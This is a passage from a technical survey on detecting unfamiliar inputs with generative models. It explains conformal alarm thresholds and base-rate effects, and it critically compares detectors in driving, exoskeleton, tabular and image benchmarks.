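Smoothing widens the spread where similar training inputs have different answers, but training does not constrain the spread for inputs far from the training data. If the nearest training inputs all have the answer 2, the generator may give values close to 2 even for a very different input, with no wide spread to indicate that the input is unfamiliar. In image reconstruction, *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) notes that sampling with a learned model of images accounts for limited measurements but ignores any mismatch with the training data. Adjusting intervals on a calibration set does not solve this unless the set includes data from the new distribution.

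Disagreement between generators is more promising. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), three separately trained flows gave consistent answers for valid conditions but different answers for conditions unlike the training data. Every prediction requires running all three flows, which is too slow for real-time use, according to the paper.

Chan and colleagues tested HyperDM on a CT scan with metal implants added along the spine and on a temperature map with an artificial hot spot over north-eastern Canada. HyperDM's estimate of epistemic uncertainty highlighted both changes. The ensemble of ten diffusion models highlighted the implants but located the hot spot less precisely, and dropout missed both. Because only one image of each kind was altered, the test cannot show how often the generators would produce the same wrong answer.

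## Connecting the component to the predictor

A detection score or a wide spread of generated answers is useful only if the rest of the system responds to it. In the simplest arrangement, a generative model scores each input and the system compares the score with a threshold that its designers chose using a calibration set. If the score is below the threshold, the predictor answers as usual. If it is above, the system can lower the confidence of its answer, pass the case to a person, or take an action that is safe without the answer, such as braking.

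In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) place several checks in series around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first check uses position and attitude sensors to confirm that the aircraft is on the kind of approach the system was designed for. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content with those of the training images. A VAE or a diffusion model could do this job instead. The network runs only after these two checks, and a final check compares its internal values with those from its correct detections.

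Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the conditions of the first check, which also revealed a problem in the data. Each further check can add false alarms. For example, if the tests of the four image properties in the second check each flag a different 1% of familiar images, that check flags 4% of them.

### A threshold with a false-alarm guarantee

A conformal p-value turns any detection score into an alarm with a limited rate of false alarms. For a new input with score $s$ and $n$ calibration inputs with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

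$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The system raises an alarm if $p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. If 3 of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.04, which triggers an alarm at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. It requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only the top five places give a p-value of 0.05 or less. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames usually are not, and a model's training examples are not exchangeable with new inputs.

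The guarantee covers only false alarms. A random score would satisfy it but would flag just 5% of unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The false-alarm rate for one particular set typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points with 99 calibration inputs, and by about half a point with 2,040.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined conformal p-values with a VAE to monitor an emergency brake in a driving simulator. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller brakes accordingly. They trained the network and the VAE on images with light rain and tested them in heavier rain, which changed the images but not how the car braked. In one test run, the error in the estimated distance grew from its usual half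 a metre to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

For each frame, the VAE draws several latent codes and decodes them, and each reconstruction error gives a p-value. The method combines the $N$ p-values into

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} a\,p_k^{\,a-1}\,da$$

which is large when many of them are small. It then keeps a running total, $S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One of the tested settings was $N=10$, $\delta=6$ and $\tau=156$. If all ten p-values are 0.5, $\log M$ is −1.6 and the total stays at zero. If all ten are 0.01, $\log M$ is 19.0, so the total grows by 13 per frame and passes the threshold after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

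With these settings, the detector raised no false alarms in 108 runs with light rain and flagged all 92 runs with heavier rain. The average delay was just under a second. A car at the starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time.

Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings with a short delay, so these results do not follow from the conformal guarantee. With zero false alarms in 108 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7% per run. The formula for $M$ treats the p-values as independent, but all ten come from the same frame, so one familiar object that the VAE reconstructs badly can lower them all. In one run, a speed-limit sign lowered them until the car had passed it.

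Cai and Koutsoukos also omit both 1s from the formula for $p$. This hardly matters with their 2,040 calibration images, but with only ten images, a familiar input would get a p-value of zero one time in eleven. Processing time also limits the number of codes. Ten codes took 37 milliseconds per frame, which fits within the 50 milliseconds between frames, but twenty took 75.

### Why most alarms can be false

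A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones:

| Of 100,000 inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar | 80 | 20 |
| 99,900 familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms (1.6%) are correct. An alarm raises the odds that an input is unfamiliar 16-fold, but only from 1:999 to about 1:62.

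This affects how much an alarm should increase the system's uncertainty. Suppose a cat-versus-dog classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and an unfamiliar input deserves 50/50. If a flagged input has a 0.016 probability of being unfamiliar, the weighted average is $0.984 \times 0.99 + 0.016 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98$, so the answer hardly changes. Serious errors can still justify a stronger response. If referring an unfamiliar input to a person always prevents an error, referring every flagged input is worthwhile when an error is more than about 63 times as bad as a referral.

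For half the alarms to be correct at the same 80% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%. With $n$ calibration inputs, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so this would take at least about 1,250 inputs. The problem is worse for video, where a 5% false-alarm rate per frame at 20 frames per second produces one false alarm every second on average. This is a good reason to accumulate evidence over several frames.

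### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a correct alarm may not indicate a wrong answer. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a self-driving controller on roads with misleading painted lines. Their detector correctly flagged unfamiliar images in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar classes. The result also applies to generative detectors, since none can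 identify unfamiliar images better than a perfect detector.

A perfect detector can also reject correct answers. The classifier still labelled 80.4% of moderately brightened photographs correctly, so rejecting them all would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions, a criterion that *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts. When Guérin and colleagues compared six existing detectors, this criterion ranked them differently from detection performance.

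The share of errors that a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches depends on how common those inputs are. If 1 input in 1,000 shows a new class and the classifier mislabels 4% of familiar inputs, it makes 4,096 errors on 100,000 inputs, and only 100 of them are on unfamiliar inputs. The detector would then catch 2.4% of the errors. Catching the rest requires another estimate of uncertainty, because they are on familiar kinds of input, such as a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog.

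### Predicting from familiar versions of the input

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, use a VAE to estimate whether an unfamiliar feature matters for the task. Their task is to predict whether a small robot car will hit something. The VAE encodes the camera image $x^*$, draws several latent codes and decodes each one into a plausible familiar image $x$. A Bayesian predictor, with a distribution over its weights $w$, then makes a prediction for each image. The result approximates

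$$p(y|x^*) = \iiint p(y|x,w)\;p(w|\text{data})\;p(x|z)\;q(z|x^*)\;dw\,dx\,dz$$

If only the wall colour is new, the familiar versions may differ in colour but all show the same corridor, so the predictions agree. The predictions disagree if an unknown object becomes a wall in some versions and open floor in others.

The car prompts a person to take over when $\mu - \beta\sigma$ is below 2 seconds, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to a collision and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. With a mean of 4 seconds and $\beta = 2$, the car continues if the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds and prompts a person to take over if the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds.

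In a simulated corridor with new wall and floor textures, adding the VAE improved all four predictors tested. It also helped when the new feature was traffic cones, at least at settings where the car rarely asked for help. McAllister and colleagues also trained the models on recordings from a real remote-controlled car in one building and tested them on 29,138 recorded movements from another. They assumed that a person who took over would always prevent the crash. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself for a given share of the time.

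| Crashes averted (%) | 50% of the time | 70% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network with VAE | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Dropout with VAE | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with VAE | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

The VAE improved performance when the car requested help often. At 90% autonomy, three of the four predictors did slightly worse with it, which is disappointing because the robot should need little supervision.

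Likelihood alone did worse than chance, since asking for help at random half the time should avert roughly half the crashes. This is possibly because a plain wall fills much of the camera image just before many crashes, and simple images tend to have high likelihoods.

The method relies on an encoder trained only on familiar images. The method assumes that the same latent factors, such as the positions of walls and obstacles, describe both familiar and unfamiliar images, and that the encoder can recognise them in both. The small VAE from the earlier sections shows how these assumptions can fail. Its ideal encoder gives (0, 4) and (0, 0) the same distribution over codes, so the predictor receives the same familiar versions of both. If the distance from the axis represented an obstacle, the predictor would miss it and might confidently predict that the way was clear.

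McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may be unreliable on unfamiliar images and that the method has no guarantee. They found that the encoder usually gave unfamiliar images codes that were rare among training images but seldom entirely new. The decoder can therefore turn these codes into sensible pictures, though not necessarily the right ones. A separate check on how much the VAE changed the image would help, but it would also raise more alarms about harmless changes.

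### Penalising actions by their consequences

An offline reinforcement learning agent learns from fixed records. It gives each action a value, which estimates the total future reward. These estimates are often too high for actions missing from the records, so the agent favours those actions. The denoising penalty for planners discouraged every departure from past experience, whereas DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, penalises an unfamiliar action only if its predicted result looks bad.

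DOSER trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions, given the state in which each occurred, and another on the states themselves. It uses the models' denoising errors to flag unfamiliar actions and states. If an action is unfamiliar, a separate model predicts the next state, and DOSER compares that state's value with the value of the state expected after the best of ten familiar actions.

| Action | Predicted next state | Effect on the action's value |
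|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Any | No adjustment |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Pulled towards the lowest possible value |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar, but worse than after the best familiar action | Pulled towards the lowest possible value |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar, and at least as good | Pulled towards a target that includes a bonus |

The target in the last row is 0.9 times the sum of the best familiar action's value and the difference between the values of the two next states. For example, if the best familiar action has a value of 55 and the next states have values of 50 and 60, the target is $0.9 \times (55 + 10) = 58.5$.

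On nine simulated locomotion tasks, DOSER averaged 93.2 points, almost the same as the 93.0 of the best earlier method. Penalising all unfamiliar actions equally gave 91.6. Sparing the promising ones raised this to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2, so the selective treatment contributed only 1.6 points. This treatment also needs a good model of what happens next. With a poorly trained model, DOSER did worse on one task than the version that penalised all unfamiliar actions.

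The choice of threshold matters even when the detection score ranks actions well. For slightly altered actions, the AUROC was 0.964, but a threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on familiar actions missed 42% of the altered ones. On some tasks, the agent performed best with a threshold at the 80th percentile of the training errors. That threshold treats a fifth of the recorded actions as unfamiliar, so it is a setting for improving performance rather than a limit on false alarms.

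### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the most common out-of-distribution detectors, which use a classifier's outputs or internal features. The outputs reflect uncertainty about which known label is correct, not about whether the input comes from another distribution. The features need only separate the known classes. When they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based detector identified dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of only 0.537.

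The conference version, *Position* (2025), limits the claim in its title to supervised classifiers. This part of the argument applies less to a generative model of whole images, which has to learn what cats look like, not just how they differ from trucks. The argument does apply to generative models trained on a classifier's features, as in OpenGAN.

Two other objections apply more directly. With unlimited familiar data, the members of an ensemble would all agree on one solution even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist, and this should also weaken scores based on disagreement between generative models. Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to be unsure about a varied set of other images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes by more than 10%. Generated images could have the same side effect, though the study tested only real ones.

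Their main objection to generative models concerns probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{unf}|x)}{P(\text{fam}|x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{unf})}{p(x|\text{fam})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{unf})}{P(\text{fam})}$$

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only $p(x|\text{fam})$. Suppose the familiar data are Gaussian with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data are Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks inputs by their value, which gives an AUROC of 0.921, the highest possible for these data.

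A density can also reflect distinctions that do not matter for detection. If cats and dogs are equally common but the data contain 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog, a model that distinguishes breeds may assign a typical dog one hundredth the probability of a typical cat. Better image generators do not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet often reconstructed pictures of textures accurately and failed badly at detecting them.

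In the Gaussian example, the wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The correct model is therefore safer when nobody knows where unfamiliar inputs will appear.

Any detector needs some assumption about $p(x|\text{unf})$. A threshold on the likelihood treats it as constant, the background-model correction uses damaged familiar images to represent unfamiliar inputs, and OpenGAN uses real unfamiliar examples. The objection is therefore a good reason to state and test the assumption, but it does not rule out generative detectors.

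Guérin and colleagues' argument leads to a different reply, that if the purpose is to avoid wrong answers, the probability that an input is unfamiliar is not quite the right quantity either. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a classifier is unsure about a familiar image with several valid labels, but a system that can give only one answer may have good reason to defer on such an image. This reply does not help when the classifier confidently labels a dog as a cat, which is where a separate model of the inputs could help most.

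## Head-to-head comparisons of reliability

Most papers on generative detectors compare a new method with a few similar ones, and fewer test different families of methods on the same task.

### An exoskeleton that switches itself off

An ankle exoskeleton adds torque to each step, and torque at the wrong moment can cause a trip. Its controller therefore has to estimate the gait phase, which is how far the wearer is through a stride. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) run a detector alongside the controller and cut the torque when a movement looks unfamiliar.

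Four detectors were trained on recordings of nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. Each input was a window of about one second from 16 sensor channels.

- Seven networks predict the gait phase, and the variance of their predictions is the detection score.
- A second ensemble predicts the sum of the correlations between the sensor channels. This target comes from the sensor data, so it needs no gait labels.
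- An autoencoder compresses each window into 28 numbers. The score measures how isolated this code is compared with neighbouring codes from the training data.
- A GAN's discriminator judges whether the window is real training data.

Each detector's threshold was the 99.5th percentile of its scores on the training data. The test used three new people, and its unfamiliar activities included sitting, lying down, standing exercises and climbing stairs.

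| Detector | AUROC | Familiar windows accepted | Unfamiliar windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, gait phase | 0.993 | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Ensemble, label-free target | 0.988 | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| GAN discriminator | 0.929 | 68.7% | 94.3% |
| Autoencoder code | 0.909 | 94.7% | 63.8% |

(The paper defines its recall as the share of unfamiliar windows found, but its other figures only add up if recall is the share of familiar windows accepted, as in this table.)

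The autoencoder's reconstruction error did not separate familiar from unfamiliar movements at any code size. Tourk and colleagues think this is because many of the unfamiliar activities involve little movement, and a nearly constant signal is easy to reconstruct. The codes worked better, but not reliably. The autoencoder's two percentages in the table added up to 184.9 on the tuning data but 158.5 on the new people and activities.

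The GAN often rejected jogging, although the training data contained plenty of it. An ideal discriminator would do this if the generator produced jogging-like signals more often than they occur in the real data, but the study did not test that explanation. The GAN was also the most sensitive to its settings.

Only the gait-phase ensemble was tested live, on three more people who walked an outdoor course with ramps, stairs, benches and kerbs. Its AUROC fell to 0.818, but the size of the drop is very uncertain because the standard deviation was 0.20 and there were so few people. The on/off decisions performed better. The detector accepted 90.1% of familiar movement and flagged 84.3% of unfamiliar movement, rates that would give a detector with only on/off output an AUROC of 0.872.

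Part of the decline came from the outdoor stairs, which were unusually shallow, with steps 15 cm high and 41 cm deep. The detector often mistook them for a ramp, and was right 71.1% of the time there, compared with 88.9% on standard stairs. Changes of activity also caused errors, because a one-second window still contains the previous movement just after a change. Excluding both sources of error improved the results, but not to the offline level, possibly because the torque changes how the wearer moves and therefore changes the sensor data.

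The ensemble's labels came from a treadmill with force sensors, and gait phase has no clear meaning for movements that do not repeat. The label-free ensemble ranked movements almost as well, which suggests that most of the advantage came from comparing several predictors rather than from the labels. Its weakness was its threshold, since one chosen on the test data would have raised the sum of its two percentages from 170.9 to 189.5.

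### Tables of measurements

Likelihood is much more dependable on tabular data than on images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared 14 methods on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection. Each method learned from half of the normal rows and then had to separate the other half from the anomalies. The likelihood of a simple normalising flow had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858. DRL, a recent neural method, was next at 0.836, and local outlier factor, an older method based on neighbouring points, reached 0.817. The comparison included no VAEs or GANs.

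The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465), where eight of the other 13 methods also did worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, so the averages are somewhat optimistic. But each method used one configuration for all 47 datasets, which limits this bias.

Their first explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions than images. If unfamiliar data tend to get higher likelihoods, each additional dimension can widen the gap. Suppose every feature has the same mean in both datasets, but a variance of 1 in the familiar data and 0.25 in the unfamiliar data. If a Gaussian model fits the familiar data perfectly, the AUROC of its likelihood is 0.295 with one feature, 0.200 with two and 0.020 with ten.

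Ten features are therefore enough for an almost complete reversal, and many tables have more than ten columns, so low dimension cannot be the whole explanation. Anomalies in tables probably also tend to vary at least as much as normal rows, or to lie well away from them.

An experiment on images supports this more limited reading. Kim and colleagues reduced each image to a small number of statistically independent components before fitting a flow. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, cutting the components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349. This made the reversal milder but did not remove it, because the AUROC was still below the chance level of 0.5. With the datasets swapped, the same cut lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862.

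Their second explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than the pixels of an image. They estimated how many dimensions each dataset really varies in. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 11 out of 3,072, or 0.4%, while for several tables it was between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. Of the 28 tables where the flow was not one of the two best methods, 82% had an estimate below half the number of columns. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 19 tables.

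### Tuning with the answers in hand

An earlier study did include VAEs and GANs, and its ranking depended on how many known anomalies were available for choosing the settings. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, compared six methods on 35 non-image datasets. They ranked the methods on each dataset from 1 (best) to 6 and averaged the ranks:

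| Basis for choosing the settings | Nearest neighbours | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | VAE | GAN | GAN with feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the test data | 3.94 | 5.63 | 3.47 | 2.07 | 3.90 | 1.99 |
| AUROC on training data with labelled anomalies | 3.13 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 2.84 | 4.46 | 2.33 |
| Precision among the top 5% of training scores | 2.57 | 4.07 | 3.24 | 2.73 | 4.90 | 3.49 |
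| Precision among the top 1% of training scores | 2.14 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 4.97 | 4.30 |

The nearest-neighbour method scores an input by its average distance to the closest training examples. Isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate an input from the rest. Feature matching trains a GAN's generator to imitate real data in both an inner layer of the discriminator and the discriminator's final output.

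When test labels were available, the feature-matching GAN and the VAE were clearly best. The last two rows are more realistic because they assume that someone can check only the most suspicious examples by hand. In the last row, nearest neighbours ranked first and the feature-matching GAN fell to fifth. Average ranks must differ by about 1.27 to be statistically distinguishable, so in that row nearest neighbours was distinguishably better than both GANs but not the VAE.

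Chance may account for part of the GAN's success in the first row. Škvára and colleagues tried up to 450 combinations of settings for the feature-matching GAN and at most five for nearest neighbours, and picked each method's best combination separately for each random split of the data. If every combination had a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of five would measure about 0.83 on average and the best of 450 about 0.89. In practice, the combinations are tested on the same data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

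The study also used a weak GAN score, which combined the discriminator's output with the distance from the input to a randomly generated example, whereas AnoGAN searches for a close match. The results are therefore weak evidence about GANs that use such a search or an encoder. Nearest neighbours was also much faster to prepare, taking 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 18 minutes to train a VAE and 14 to train a GAN.

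*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) extended this kind of test to 40 tabular and six image datasets and organised its experiments around the conditions that most affected the outcome.

### Faults in a simulated lander

In reinforcement learning, an input can look normal and still be the wrong consequence of the last action. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests for this in a game where an agent lands a spacecraft. It introduces nine kinds of fault a third of the way through an episode, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control or altered physics. Eight detectors learned from 30 normal episodes and then scored 20 episodes with each fault. These are the six best:

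| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay before an alarm (steps, at most 334) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a dynamics-model ensemble | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
| Distance from the average, scaled by covariance | 0.649 | 109 |

The best detector uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among their sampled predictions. It did much better than ensemble disagreement, probably because it compares the predictions with what happened. Networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The detector has to wait for the outcome, which is a disadvantage for a safety system.

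The autoencoder was not the best detector for any of the faults. The faults that were hardest to detect left individual states looking normal. The best AUROC was 0.697 when the sensors reported old readings and 0.636 when the physics changed only while the main engine was firing.

A high AUROC did not ensure a timely alarm. The dynamics-model detector's threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, which was so strict that the detector never raised an alarm for the main-engine fault. The time-series detector, which summarises recent readings with statistics such as averages and trends, had a slightly lower AUROC but usually reacted much sooner.

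Scores can drift during a normal episode, so comparing scores after a fault with scores before it favors any detector whose score rises with time. In the benchmark, a detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.901 in that comparison, but 0.539 when faulty and normal episodes were compared at the same time step. The table uses the same-time-step comparison.

These results come from one game and one trained agent, and the only model tested from the three families was a plain autoencoder. A VAE or a diffusion model trained on whole sequences of states and actions might do better.

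### Scores from a classifier's own features

For images, the strongest competitor is often a classifier that the system already has. For example, the distance from an input's internal features in that classifier to those of the nearest training images can serve as a detection score, without a second model.

On OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, the prototype VAE developed by Orglmeister and colleagues beat the nearest-neighbour score on MNIST but did worse on more varied images. With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, the VAE's AUROC was 0.696 for near-OOD images and 0.801 for far-OOD images, compared with 0.808 and 0.980 for nearest neighbours. The VAE did well on the uniform pictures from the commuter train, where a deep ensemble did worse than usual. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that these pictures were too similar for the predictions of the ensemble's members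 to differ enough.

A generative model can also learn the distribution of a classifier's features instead of pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained diffusion models on the features of ResNet-18 classifiers. They computed both the likelihood of each image's features and the density of the noise vector that the diffusion path assigns to those features.

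| AUROC, near / far | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Diffusion, density of the noise vector | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
| Diffusion, error by class | 0.877 / 0.904 | 0.795 / 0.768 | 0.809 / 0.857 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |

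Computing likelihood on features instead of pixels removed its best-known failure. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, the likelihood of the features had an AUROC of 0.933, whereas Heng and colleagues had measured 0.091 for the same pair with a diffusion model trained on pixels. Kim and colleagues also found that a flow worked well on features from pretrained networks, with an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.584 on SVHN.

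Järve and colleagues conclude that density in feature space is comparable to the leading methods. This is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, where the likelihood was close to chance on near images. A single Gaussian did better on the same features, so the features contained useful information that the diffusion model missed. They suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of new familiar images had drifted away from those of the training images, which suggests overfitting.

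The error by class performed much better on ImageNet-200. It measures how well the diffusion model denoises the features when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes, then checks whether one class stands out. An input that is equally hard to denoise under all five classes gets the same score as one that is equally easy under all five, so the score is closer to a second check on the class than to a measure of how rare the input is.

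The diffusion models seem to have added little, even where they matched nearest neighbours. Training them took over three hours for each CIFAR dataset and about 19 hours for ImageNet-200, and nearest neighbours was better in all six columns of near and far results. Both approaches also miss any information that the classifier's features leave out.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many classifier-based scores across network types, training methods and datasets, and found that no single score was always best. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on unfamiliar images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on images further from it. For fine-tuned vision transformers,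 the leading scores mostly measured how badly a simple linear model of familiar features reconstructed new ones. Reconstruction error can therefore be a strong signal that an input is unfamiliar, even without a generative network.

Järve and colleagues picked six competing scores because they ranked highly on OpenOOD. This makes the comparison with generative models demanding, but it gives the competing scores an advantage that a user with a new dataset would not have. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly solve this problem by predicting a shortlist of suitable scores from eight measurements of the classifier's features and weights on the training data, without using any unfamiliar images. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, using the best score on the shortlist brought results 55% to 80% closer to those of the best available score than always using the strongest single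 score did. A user would still have to find out which score on the shortlist was best.

Results on medical images are also mixed. On the retinal scans described earlier, a pretrained vision transformer clearly beat f-AnoGAN and a VAE, but largely because it had been trained on artificial defects. For classifier-based scores, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score consistently beat the highest softmax probability and another in which feature-based scores did best.

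### How the test changes the ranking

How researchers prepare the images can matter more than which detector they use. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels and CelebA's pictures of faces are larger, so researchers have to resize one set before testing a detector on both. Bomatter and colleagues highlight the effect on DiffPath, which follows an image's path to noise. Its AUROC was 0.999 with the CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged and 0.502 with the faces shrunk instead.

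Enlarging a small photograph makes it blurry because the new pixels are estimated from their neighbours. If the unfamiliar images are sharp, a detector can separate the two sets by blur alone, without learning anything about faces or animals. An AUROC of 0.999 in this test would therefore not show that the detector can recognise a new kind of object, though detecting blur may be useful in a real camera. For this reason, Bomatter and colleagues always shrank the larger images in their comparison.

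The choice of datasets can also reverse a ranking. In the comparison of likelihood corrections, WAIC was ahead of plain likelihood on average when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set but well behind when SVHN was, so results from only one of these familiar sets could favor either method. In the DUO benchmark, DDPM-OOD did very well on some pairs of datasets and worse than guessing on another.

Whether an unfamiliar dataset is labelled "near" or "far" depends on the familiar dataset and on who assigns the label. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace this judgement with distances computed by CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and sort the unfamiliar datasets into three groups. By this measure, house numbers are at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet. The grouping stayed much the same with different versions of CLIP, but CLIP distances may not match how difficult a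 dataset is for a particular detector.
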